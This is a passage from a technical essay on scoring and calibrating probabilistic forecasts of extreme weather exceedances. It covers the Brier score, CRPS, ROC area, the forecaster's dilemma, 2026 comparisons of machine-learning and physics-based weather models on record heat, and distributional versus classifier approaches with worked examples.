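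The table also shows that two proper scores can disagree. A constant forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.0025, but an infinitely worse logarithmic score. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, make the general point that strictly proper scores all favour the true distribution but can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so it is best to choose the score before looking at the results.

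If p is the share of M independent ensemble members above the threshold, and q is the probability that any one member is above it, sampling error adds q(1 − q)/M to the expected Brier score, which favours larger ensembles. A "fair" version of the score removes this effect by subtracting p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from the score for each case. The fair score suits a comparison of the underlying models, but the ordinary score is better for a user who will act on the raw share of members.

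### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can be split into parts that show why one forecaster beats another. Group the n cases by forecast probability, so that group k has nₖ cases with forecast pₖ and observed frequency fₖ, and let f be the overall frequency. Then the average Brier score is

(1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The reliability term, Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²/n, measures the distance from the diagonal of a reliability diagram, so smaller is better. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, measures how well the forecasts separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Uncertainty, f(1 − f), depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster.

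The earlier forecaster gave 2% on 500 days and 18% on another 500, but the event happened on 10% of days in both groups. Reliability is 0.08² = 0.0064, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.09, so the score is 0.0964. Always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.09. If the event had happened on 2% and 18% of days, as forecast, reliability would be 0 and resolution 0.0064, for a score of 0.0836.

When most forecast probabilities occur only once, the groups are too small for this to work, but the analyst can use the recalibrated probabilities from a CORP curve instead. The reliability term is then the amount by which recalibration improves the score, and the resolution term is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts score better than a constant forecast of the overall frequency.

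### The CRPS and its threshold-weighted form

The Brier score judges one threshold. Adding it up over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (S(z) − 1{y > z})² dz,

where y is the outcome and 1{y > z} is 1 if y exceeds z and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score at threshold z. Since the true distribution minimises the expected Brier score at every threshold, it also minimises the expected CRPS.

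The CRPS has the units of the forecast quantity. If the temperature reaches 36°C, the normal forecast with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C scores 3.9°C. A point forecast of 31°C would score 5°C, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error.

Most of those thresholds may be irrelevant to someone who worries about heat. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only thresholds above a chosen t:

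twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (S(z) − 1{y > z})² dz.

We get the same result by raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t, as in a censored distribution, and computing the ordinary CRPS. The score reflects both the chance of an exceedance and its size, and it remains proper because the threshold doesn't depend on the outcome. Errors in how the forecast spreads probability below t don't affect the score.

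Scoring days without an exceedance as well discourages forecasters from overstating the chance of one. With t = 35°C, the running forecast scores 0.974°C on a day that reaches 36°C and 0.0002°C on a day that stays below 35°C. If the forecaster shifts the whole distribution up by 2°C to look better on hot days, the score improves to 0.798°C on the day that reaches 36°C but rises to about 0.014°C on days that stay below 35°C. If hot days all reach 36°C, the shift improves the average score only when they make up more than about 1 day in 13, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 44 has no reason to make it.

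### What the ROC area leaves out

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well forecasts rank cases by risk. If a forecaster issues a warning whenever the forecast probability is above some cutoff, the hit rate is the share of exceedances that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-exceedances that had one. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen exceedance had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-exceedance, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 indicates no ranking ability, and 1 indicates perfect ranking.

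In the earlier table of eight forecasts, exceedances followed forecasts of 20%, 60% and 90%. Pairing each exceedance with each of the five non-exceedances gives 15 pairs. The exceedance had the higher forecast in 11 of them, so the area under the ROC curve is 11/15, or 0.73. Dividing all eight probabilities by ten would make them far too low without changing their ranking or the area.

The ROC area does not measure calibration. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026), one system had an ROC area of 0.965 but forecast 2.7 times as many heat records as occurred, while another had an area of 0.889 and forecast only 9% too many.

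A high area under the ROC curve can also make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. Suppose the event happens once in 1,000 cases, and some cutoff gives a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 cases there would be 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so about 98% of warnings would be false.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why asking who predicted the last disaster is a bad way to choose a forecaster. If we score only the cases in which an extreme occurred, always predicting an extreme becomes a good strategy, and honest forecasters look incompetent.

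If only exceedances are scored, the Brier penalty is always (1 − p)², so forecasting p = 1 every time gives the best score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) states the general result that applying a proper score only to chosen outcomes is equivalent to using an improper one.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. For each one, they drew a signal μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ, the unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and the extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it.

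| Forecaster | Point forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist's error is smaller. Those outcomes average about 2.1, but the signals behind them average only 0.7, because a very high outcome usually combines a fairly high signal with a lot of luck. Even the best possible point forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low on these cases, while the extremist's is about 1.1 too high. In this model, the perfect forecast falls short of an outcome y by two-thirds of y on average, so its apparent bias grows steadily with the size of the event.

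The remedy is to fix the thresholds in advance and score every case, with a weighted score if the tail matters most. Selecting cases by the forecast, as in a reliability diagram, is also safe for checking calibration. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later supplied one. It splits the squared error at a threshold into two scores, and forecasting the mean gives the best expected value of each.

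It is less clear whether weighting improves on the ordinary scores, and simulations by Lerch and colleagues cast doubt on it. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that a weighted score can recognise a forecast that is good in the region of interest, where an ordinary score may reject it for being poor elsewhere. That is a good reason to use a weighted score when only the tail matters to the user.

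### Why a good score can't vouch for the far tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) established in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that even a proper score applied to every case has a limit. They start with forecasts of a single tail property, such as the shape parameter ξ. A mixture of two distributions has the larger of their two ξ values, however small the weight on the heavier tail.

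No score always favours the true ξ in expectation. Suppose one did, and consider mixtures of a normal distribution, which has ξ = 0, and a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, which has ξ = 1/4. As the weight on the Student t increases from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected scores for reporting 0 and reporting 1/4 changes linearly, from favouring 0 to favouring 1/4. The two reports must therefore tie at some weight in between. But every mixture with some weight on the Student t has ξ = 1/4, so the score would have to favour 1/4 at that weight, which contradicts the tie.

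Reporting the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. Write E(A; B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B. Let F be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and M the mixture (1 − λ)F + λH. Because the score is proper, E(M; M) ≤ E(F; M). Outcomes from M come from F with probability 1 − λ and from H with probability λ, so we can expand both sides and rearrange:

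E(M; F) − E(F; F) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [E(F; H) − E(H; H)].

If the bracket is finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does. When λ is small, M therefore scores almost as well as the truth, even though its far tail has the same shape as H's.

For example, suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and the forecast puts 99% weight on that distribution and 1% on a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance. The Student t component raises the expected CRPS by less than one part in a million, but it makes the forecast probability of exceeding 8 nearly 3 billion times too high.

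The true distribution still has the best expected score, but its lead can be too small to detect in any realistic sample. Allen and colleagues point out that weighted scores have the same limitation, and prove that using a whole class of scores together doesn't remove it. This is one of their reasons for checking tail calibration separately.

We can still compare forecasts at a fixed threshold. If the forecast probability is p and the true one is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² worse than it would be for a forecast of q, and with enough cases we can detect the difference. But we can't assume the result holds at a much more extreme threshold.

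### Do physics-based or machine-learning models forecast extremes better?

In 2026, several groups compared weather models on extremes and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they made different choices about scoring.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three machine-learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European centre's physics-based model. It defines a record as a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately. Across all cases, the machine-learning models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors on records of heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. In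 a press release from KIT (2026), Zhang's institution, co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

Scoring forecasts only on observed records creates the forecaster's dilemma. These machine-learning models are particularly affected because they were trained to minimise average error, so they forecast something close to the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as the real weather. Zhang and colleagues also found that the machine-learning models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, and took this as evidence that the models can't extrapolate. But the perfect forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows the same pattern.

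The dilemma alone doesn't explain the result of Zhang and colleagues, who recognised it and ran further checks. HRES also scored higher on precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that were forecast), which together account for false alarms. It also did better on cases selected because both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then applied several scores to the same forecasts. Zhang, the lead author of the earlier study, was a co-author. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in 2022. For heat records, pooled over lead times of 1 to 10 days, the models made very different kinds of error:

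| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't occur | Records forecast per record observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally scored best when only observed records were counted. When all cases were scored with the threshold-weighted squared error, it came last at longer lead times and Aurora was generally best. That score also treats errors unequally. It penalises a forecast 1°C above the threshold followed by an outcome 1°C below it three times as heavily as the reverse, which may be the wrong way round for someone who fears a missed heatwave. Splitting the score into components showed that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in miscalibration.

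Another approach is to recalibrate every model before scoring it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned each point forecast into a distribution using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, then computed the threshold-weighted CRPS. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time. They fitted the distributions to the same data they scored, so the scores measure how informative a forecast could be after an ideal correction. When they fitted the correction to 2018–2019 data and applied it to 2020 forecasts from Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

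### What happens when ensembles compete?

Comparisons between ensembles are the most relevant for exceedance probabilities, because ensembles supply probabilities directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the European centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, over land in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% lower Brier score than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen had a 21% lower one. Correcting the physics-based ensemble with EMOS lowered its score by only 14%.

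The physics-based ensemble also gave records too little probability. Its occurrence ratio was 1.48, compared with about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had much smaller errors on records than the average of the physics-based ensemble. Both come from the same forecasting system, so scoring forecasts only on records penalises averaging even without machine learning.

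*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four machine-learning ensembles with the same physics-based one, again for 2022. Two days ahead, the machine-learning ensembles had a threshold-weighted CRPS 18–34% lower for heat records and 34–41% lower for cold records. At ten days, their advantage for heat records was 2–10%. For wind records at two days, three of the four scored better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, scored 29% worse.

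They also separated the cases with a record from those without. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat at two days came from cases without a record. In cases with one, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Giving little probability to records that don't happen is a skill, and it reduces false alarms. But a user who mainly wants more probability on the records that do happen would gain much less from WeatherNext 2 than its overall score suggests.

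### The choice of "truth"

All these studies also had to choose a reference for the actual weather. Two common references are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions that HRES forecasts start from. In Wessel and colleagues' data, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

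In their main results, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the machine-learning models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This is standard practice, because each reference suits the models built on it, but it meant that the models were tested on different sets of records. In a separate test of operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, they evaluated every model against the operational analysis, and HRES still performed best, though that reference may slightly favour it. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the two-day-ahead forecasts for 2020. On ERA5's temperature records, they found that all three machine-learning models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

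The ensemble results also depend on the reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both of its models. When they switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 did better on heat records even against ERA5. Their grid was six times coarser, which probably smoothed out much of the mountain detail on which the two references differ.

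Weather stations offer a more independent test, although both references use some station data. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. This is the best evidence so far that machine-learning ensembles give better probabilities of record heat, though it covers only one year. The evidence for wind is weaker because the rankings vary between models and there is no comparable station test.

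## Is it better to model the whole distribution or the exceedance itself?

For rare events it is usually better to model the whole distribution, as long as the chosen family is roughly right. The alternative is to train a classifier, a model that learns from past cases labelled 1 if Y passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The best-known classifier is logistic regression, which makes the log-odds of an exceedance a linear function of a predictor x, such as the ensemble mean:

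log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx.

Fitting sets a and b to minimise the average logarithmic score over past cases. A neural network can replace the straight line with a more flexible function. Both models output the exceedance probability directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a shape for the tail.

### What the labels leave out

When a classifier is trained to predict whether the temperature will exceed 35°C, a day that reached 34.9°C and a day that reached 22°C have the same label. The 34.9°C day is good evidence that similar weather could bring an exceedance, but the classifier can't use that evidence.

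The simplest case shows how much this costs. Suppose there are no predictors, and we have n independent outcomes from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ. The best a classifier can do is forecast the observed frequency of exceedances, which has variance p(1 − p)/n. The distributional method estimates the mean, with variance σ²/n, and reads the probability off the curve. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, a small error d in the mean changes the probability by about φ(z)d/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The variance of the estimated probability is therefore about φ(z)²/n, and the ratio of the two variances is

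φ(z)²/(p(1 − p)) ≈ pz² ≈ 2p ln(1/p)

for small p, because φ(z) is close to zp far into the tail and z² grows like 2 ln(1/p). The classifier needs this many times as many cases for the same precision:

| Event probability | Known standard deviation | Estimated standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 14 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 88 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 638 | 81 |

Having to estimate the standard deviation removes much of the advantage, but the advantage still grows as the event becomes rarer.

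### The same argument with predictors

Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, extend this reasoning to forecasts that change from case to case. They write the outcome as Y = μ + ν. The signal μ, the part that the available data could predict, has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The noise ν is unpredictable and normal with variance σ². Given μ, the chance of exceeding a threshold Q is Φ((μ − Q)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF.

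The distributional model estimates μ by least squares and puts it into this formula, while the classifier learns the probability from the labels. Baggio and Muzy measure each method's error by the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones. With N training cases, a noise-to-signal ratio η² = σ²/s² and an event that happens with overall frequency p, the errors for small p are approximately

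classifier: (K₁/N) × p^(η²/(2+η²)) × [ln(1/p)]^(−1/(2+η²))

distribution: (K₂/N) × p^((2+2η²)/(2+η²)) × [ln(1/p)]^((1+η²)/(2+η²)).

The second divided by the first is (K₂/K₁) × p ln(1/p), because the exponents of p differ by 1 for any η, as do the exponents of the logarithm. Going from a 1-in-100 event to a 1-in-1,000 event cuts the distributional method's error relative to the classifier's by a factor of about 6.7. The factor p appears because the classifier's information comes from roughly Np exceedances, whereas the distributional method learns from all N outcomes.

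K₁ and K₂ depend on the models and on η, but not on p. The formula therefore gives the rate at which the distributional method improves relative to the classifier, but not the event frequency at which it becomes better.

The result also assumes that the forecaster knows σ, that σ never changes, and that the chosen family is right. It requires a large training set, estimates with negligible bias, and many exceedances even though each is rare. To get closed formulas, Baggio and Muzy also treat the models' sensitivity to their parameters as constant. Judging by the table above, the assumption that σ is known matters most. In the simple case, having to estimate σ multiplies the ratio by roughly another ln(1/p).

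### Testing the theory in a simulation

Baggio and Muzy then trained two small neural networks, identical except for their output and training objective, on simulated data. The signal was a weighted sum of sines and cosines of 12 random inputs. Each training set had 65,536 cases, so an event with probability 0.001 occurred about 66 times. They repeated the training on 30 such sets, with noise-to-signal ratios of 1 and 10.

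For event probabilities p from 0.001 to 0.3, the errors followed the predicted curves. However, Baggio and Muzy fitted a constant for each curve, so the agreement supports how the errors were predicted to vary with p, but not their predicted size.

They also compared warnings using the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The forecaster warns whenever the forecast probability is above p. The distributional model's score rose steadily as the event became rarer. In this model, rare exceedances come mostly from cases with an unusually high signal, which makes them easier to recognise. The classifier's score also rose at first, but fell for the rarest events because it had too few examples of them.

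### Wind and rain in southeastern France

Real weather is harder, because neither wind nor rain is normally distributed and their spread changes from day to day. Baggio and Muzy forecast wind and hourly rain one to six hours ahead, using 2016–2018 data from 278 stations for wind and 268 for rain. Both methods used the same network, which combined recent station observations with forecasts from two Météo-France weather models, with one distributional model per variable and one classifier per threshold.

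For wind, the network output the parameters of the M-Rice distribution, a three-parameter family from turbulence research. For rain, it output a probability of no rain and a log-normal distribution for positive amounts. The next table gives the logarithmic scores, where lower is better. The "constant" column, calculated from the event frequency, shows the score for always forecasting that frequency.

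| Variable and lead time | Event frequency | Constant | Classifier | Distribution | Reduction from classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind, 1 hour | 5% | 0.199 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 11% |
| Wind, 1 hour | 0.5% | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 47% |
| Wind, 6 hours | 5% | 0.199 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 14% |
| Wind, 6 hours | 0.5% | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 42% |
| Rain, 1 hour | about 4% | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 8% |
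| Rain, 1 hour | about 0.4% | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 28% |
| Rain, 6 hours | about 4% | 0.168 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 11% |
| Rain, 6 hours | about 0.4% | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 39% |

The distributional model scores better than the classifier in every row, and by a much larger margin for the rarer events. The ROC areas show the same pattern, and for the rarer rain event six hours ahead, the area was 0.941 for the distributional model and 0.872 for the classifier.

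The last row also suggests that the classifier could have been better. It scored worse than a constant forecast, which any classifier can match by ignoring its inputs, so it had probably overfitted. Baggio and Muzy didn't tune the training settings extensively, and a simpler classifier might have closed some of the gap.

The results for rain differed from the theory in one respect. The distributional model's Peirce score for wind rose as events became rarer, as in the simulation, but for rain it stayed near 0.85 one hour ahead and 0.75 six hours ahead. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs are more useful for distinguishing wet hours from dry ones than extreme rain from moderate rain.

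The choice of family made little difference. Replacing the log-normal with an inverse Gaussian gave similar Brier skill, and a Weibull did slightly worse. Earlier work by the same researchers found comparable scores for wind with M-Rice, Weibull and gamma distributions. The similarity is plausible if most exceedances happen when the whole forecast distribution has shifted upwards, because the threshold is then no longer far out in that day's tail. But these results don't show that the families would agree at a threshold well above those tested, where the assumed tail matters more.

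### What the referee objected to

The journal published an anonymous referee's report on the first version, *Review of manuscript egusphere-2026-3111* (2026). The referee called the Gaussian model "relatively simple" and complained that the main text left out strong assumptions. They saw little connection between the theory and the applications, since wind and rain don't follow the model, and asked why the theoretical curves needed calibrated constants. They also pointed out that neural networks need a lot of data, so a shortage of exceedances hurts them more than it hurts simpler classifiers.

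In August, on the public discussion page for *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), Baggio and Muzy agreed that the formulas apply only under the model's assumptions. They replied that they had used the weather data to check whether the same qualitative pattern appears under more realistic conditions, not to validate the formulas. This is a fair defence, and the weather data do show the pattern.

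The referee also objected to the claim that the success of distributional models doesn't depend much on the family, expecting a model with a completely inappropriate family to perform worse than the classifier. The revised paper acknowledges that a bad choice of family could remove the advantage.

The referee also asked how uncertain the score differences were, given the small test set, which covers 5% of the dates, or about 55 days. The published scores cover about 160 days because they pool the test dates with the validation dates, which had already been used to decide when to stop training. The same storm can also affect several stations, so the effective sample of rare events is small, and the tables give no margins of error. For these reasons, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the percentages.

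### Earlier evidence from ocean waves

Cerqueira and Torgo (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Exceedance Probability Forecasting via Regression*, using the wave-height method described at the start. They used hourly data from a buoy near Halifax, Canada, to forecast whether waves would pass the 99th percentile, about 3.17 m, between 1 and 24 hours later. They left out cases where the waves had already passed that height in the previous six hours.

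Three of the point-forecasting models, combined with a Weibull distribution, had higher average areas under the ROC curve than logistic regression and two random-forest classifiers. One of those classifiers was trained on artificially balanced data, which helped only slightly. A linear point-forecasting model did worse than the classifiers, so training on wave heights doesn't make up for a poor model.

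The study compares the methods by ROC area, which measures how well each method ranks the forecasts but not how well its probabilities are calibrated. The Weibull has the same scale and shape for every forecast, so it barely affects the ranking.

The probabilities themselves are doubtful. Cerqueira and Torgo set the Weibull's location to the point forecast. A standard Weibull's location is its lowest possible value, so the distribution rules out waves lower than forecast. They also fitted its scale and shape to the wave heights instead of the forecast errors. With a scale of 1.2 m and a shape of 1.5, for example, a forecast of 2 m would give a 38% chance of waves above 3.17 m. A distribution fitted to the errors would keep the good ranking and give more believable probabilities.

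### When a classifier wins

More data reduces a classifier's random error, but it doesn't repair a wrong family. Suppose the outcomes follow the Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster uses a normal with the correct mean and variance. The table shows how many cases it takes before the observed frequency is typically closer to the truth than the normal is:

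| Threshold | True probability | Normal | Cases needed | Exceedances expected in them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.159 | 54 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.0237 | 0.0228 | 25,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.0066 | 0.0013 | 240 | 1.6 |

For a rare event, if the probability from the distribution family is wrong by a fraction b of the true value, counting exceedances becomes more accurate after about 1/b² of them. That is 100 exceedances for a 10% error and 4 for a 50% error. A classifier with predictors needs more, because it also has to estimate how the probability varies with them. So a classifier suits common events and long records, and is also worth trying when the forecaster has good reason to distrust the distribution's tail.

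Long records seem to help. Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, had 15 to 25 years of training forecasts. They generally preferred both logistic regression and a normal distribution with regressed parameters to a third method, but neither of the two was clearly better than the other.

Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, compared a German weather service system, which uses logistic regression to estimate the chance of gusts above each warning level, with neural networks that forecast whole distributions. The networks mostly did better, although the researchers had expected models built for particular thresholds to have the advantage, since these are trained on the event that matters. For gusts above 25 knots in 2020, the networks had better Brier scores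 except in the first few hours. The logistic system had the latest gust observations as inputs, and when the researchers gave these to one of the networks, it scored slightly better in those hours too. The systems differ in too many other ways for these results to show which approach is better.

### Keeping several thresholds consistent

A classifier for each threshold can also produce contradictions. Suppose x is the ensemble mean rainfall in millimetres, and two separate logistic regressions give these log-odds:

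more than 5 mm: −3 + 0.3x

more than 10 mm: −6 + 0.6x.

The lines cross at x = 10. At x = 12, the chance of more than 5 mm is 65% and the chance of more than 10 mm is 77%, which is impossible. Two lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, though perhaps outside the range of the data. A full distribution can't produce this contradiction, because its survival function never increases as the threshold rises.

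Extended logistic regression, which Daniel Wilks proposed in 2009, prevents the crossing by fitting all thresholds together. As *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) explains, it uses one regression for every threshold. The threshold q becomes a predictor itself, often through its square root:

log-odds of more than q mm = a + bx − c√q, with c > 0.

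The lines for different values of q are now parallel. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 1.6, an ensemble mean of 12 mm gives a 63% chance of more than 5 mm and a 28% chance of more than 10 mm. The same equation gives a 4.5% chance of more than 20 mm, even if no classifier was trained at that threshold.

This works because the equation is the survival function of a logistic distribution for the square root of rainfall, with location (a + bx)/c and scale 1/c. Censoring assigns the probability below zero to dry days. Extended logistic regression is therefore also a distributional method and, like the others, assumes a tail shape.

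The scale 1/c is the same every day, so the basic version can't give a wider distribution when the ensemble members are more spread out. In *Heteroscedastic extended logistic regression for postprocessing of ensemble guidance*, Messner, Mayr and colleagues let the scale depend on the ensemble spread.

Ordered logistic regression, a closely related method, keeps the common slope but estimates a separate intercept for each threshold. Its probabilities are coherent without any assumption about how they fall between thresholds, but it gives no probability for a threshold that wasn't used in training.

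Extended logistic regression is still fitted to labels. In *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing*, Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013) note that it fits a logistic distribution using the probabilities of selected categories. They compare it with censored regression, which fits the distribution to the measured amounts. A forecaster willing to assume a logistic distribution could use the measurements and keep the information from near misses.

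The gain may be small when the thresholds are not extreme. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013), EMOS forecasts fitted to measured rainfall had a slightly, but not significantly, better CRPS than extended logistic regression. They had better resolution but were less reliable.

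## How can miscalibrated exceedance probabilities be corrected?

Forecasters can correct exceedance probabilities after training, using past forecasts and outcomes, or they can change how they train the model. Either way, they need to check the result at the threshold they care about, because a correction that improves the forecast overall can make its tail worse.

### Better temperature forecasts, worse record probabilities

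Wang and colleagues found this problem in forecasts of daily maximum temperature for 2022. They used forecasts issued daily from 15 March to 31 December, one to seven days ahead, for 6,693 land cells on a coarse global grid. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the highest value in ERA5 for the same cell and calendar month in 1979–2017.

They applied EMOS with a normal distribution to WeatherNext 2, the European centre's physics-based ensemble and Pangu-Weather. They refitted it for each forecast, using the latest 60 daily forecasts with known outcomes and pooling each cell with its neighbours. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast, so they measured its spread from earlier forecasts for the same day. The forecast-to-observed ratio in this table is above 1 when the forecasts give records too much probability:

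| System | CRPS, raw (°C) | CRPS, EMOS (°C) | Forecast-to-observed ratio, raw | Ratio, EMOS | Record Brier score, raw (×10⁻⁴) | Brier score, EMOS (×10⁻⁴) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.964 | 0.687 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| European ensemble | 1.023 | 0.815 | 1.09 | 2.81 | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.163 | 0.796 | 0.67 | 2.93 | 29.7 | 29.7 |

EMOS cut the CRPS by 20–32%, but all three systems then forecast two to three times as many records as occurred. The problem was clearest for the European ensemble, whose raw forecasts had nearly the right total number of records. EMOS made both that total and the Brier score for records worse.

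(The raw ratio of 0.37 for WeatherNext 2 may look odd, since the station and record study by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found almost the right frequency of records for the same model. They used the operational analysis as the truth, which probably explains much of the difference.)

The CRPS can improve while the tail gets worse because records make up only 0.3% of the cases. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C, but the forecast has a standard deviation of 2.2°C. The expected CRPS is only 0.24% worse, while the forecast chance of passing 37°C is 2.4 times too high. Minimising the CRPS therefore does little to prevent such an error if it improves the forecasts of ordinary temperatures.

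Ignoring parameter uncertainty usually makes a plug-in tail too thin, so it doesn't explain the excess here. Wang and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the fitted mean, the fitted spread and the normal shape.

They also tested an alternative called spatially conditioned tail-aware calibration (STAC), a neural network that turns Pangu-Weather forecasts into a 50-member ensemble and is trained with an extra loss term for the tail. The next table gives the forecast-to-observed ratios at higher thresholds. The last two thresholds are half and one standard deviation above the old record, based on that month's day-to-day variation. For Pangu-Weather, the table uses a different version of EMOS, fitted once to 2018–2020 data.

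| Threshold | Exceedances | STAC | WeatherNext 2, EMOS | Pangu-Weather, EMOS | European ensemble, EMOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99th percentile | 307,394 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Record | 42,007 | 1.07 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.81 |
| Record + 0.5 SD | 6,106 | 1.02 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 5.30 |
| Record + 1 SD | 654 | 0.91 | 6.71 | 3.47 | 12.48 |

The EMOS errors grow quickly with the threshold, and the table may understate them. Wang and colleagues represented each EMOS distribution by 50 quantiles, the highest at level 0.99, so any exceedance probability below 1% became zero. STAC's ratios stay close to 1, although the 95% interval at the highest threshold runs from 0.59 to 1.77.

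STAC also had a better Brier score for records than WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, at 21.2 against 23.8 (×10⁻⁴). All of the gain came from cases without a record. When a record occurred, STAC had usually given it a lower probability than WeatherNext 2 with EMOS had, and its loss on those cases was higher. STAC's overall ratio of forecast to observed records was good, but it still had regional errors. Seven days ahead, it forecast 1.7 times as many records as occurred in the fifth of cells where the record is closest to the 99th percentile.

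### Remapping the probability at one threshold

If only one threshold matters, the forecaster can correct the exceedance probability directly, without changing the distribution. The simplest method is to fit an isotonic regression to past forecasts and outcomes, as in a CORP diagram, and read the corrected probability off the fitted curve. A curve fitted to the eight forecasts in the earlier table would change a new forecast of 40% to 33%.

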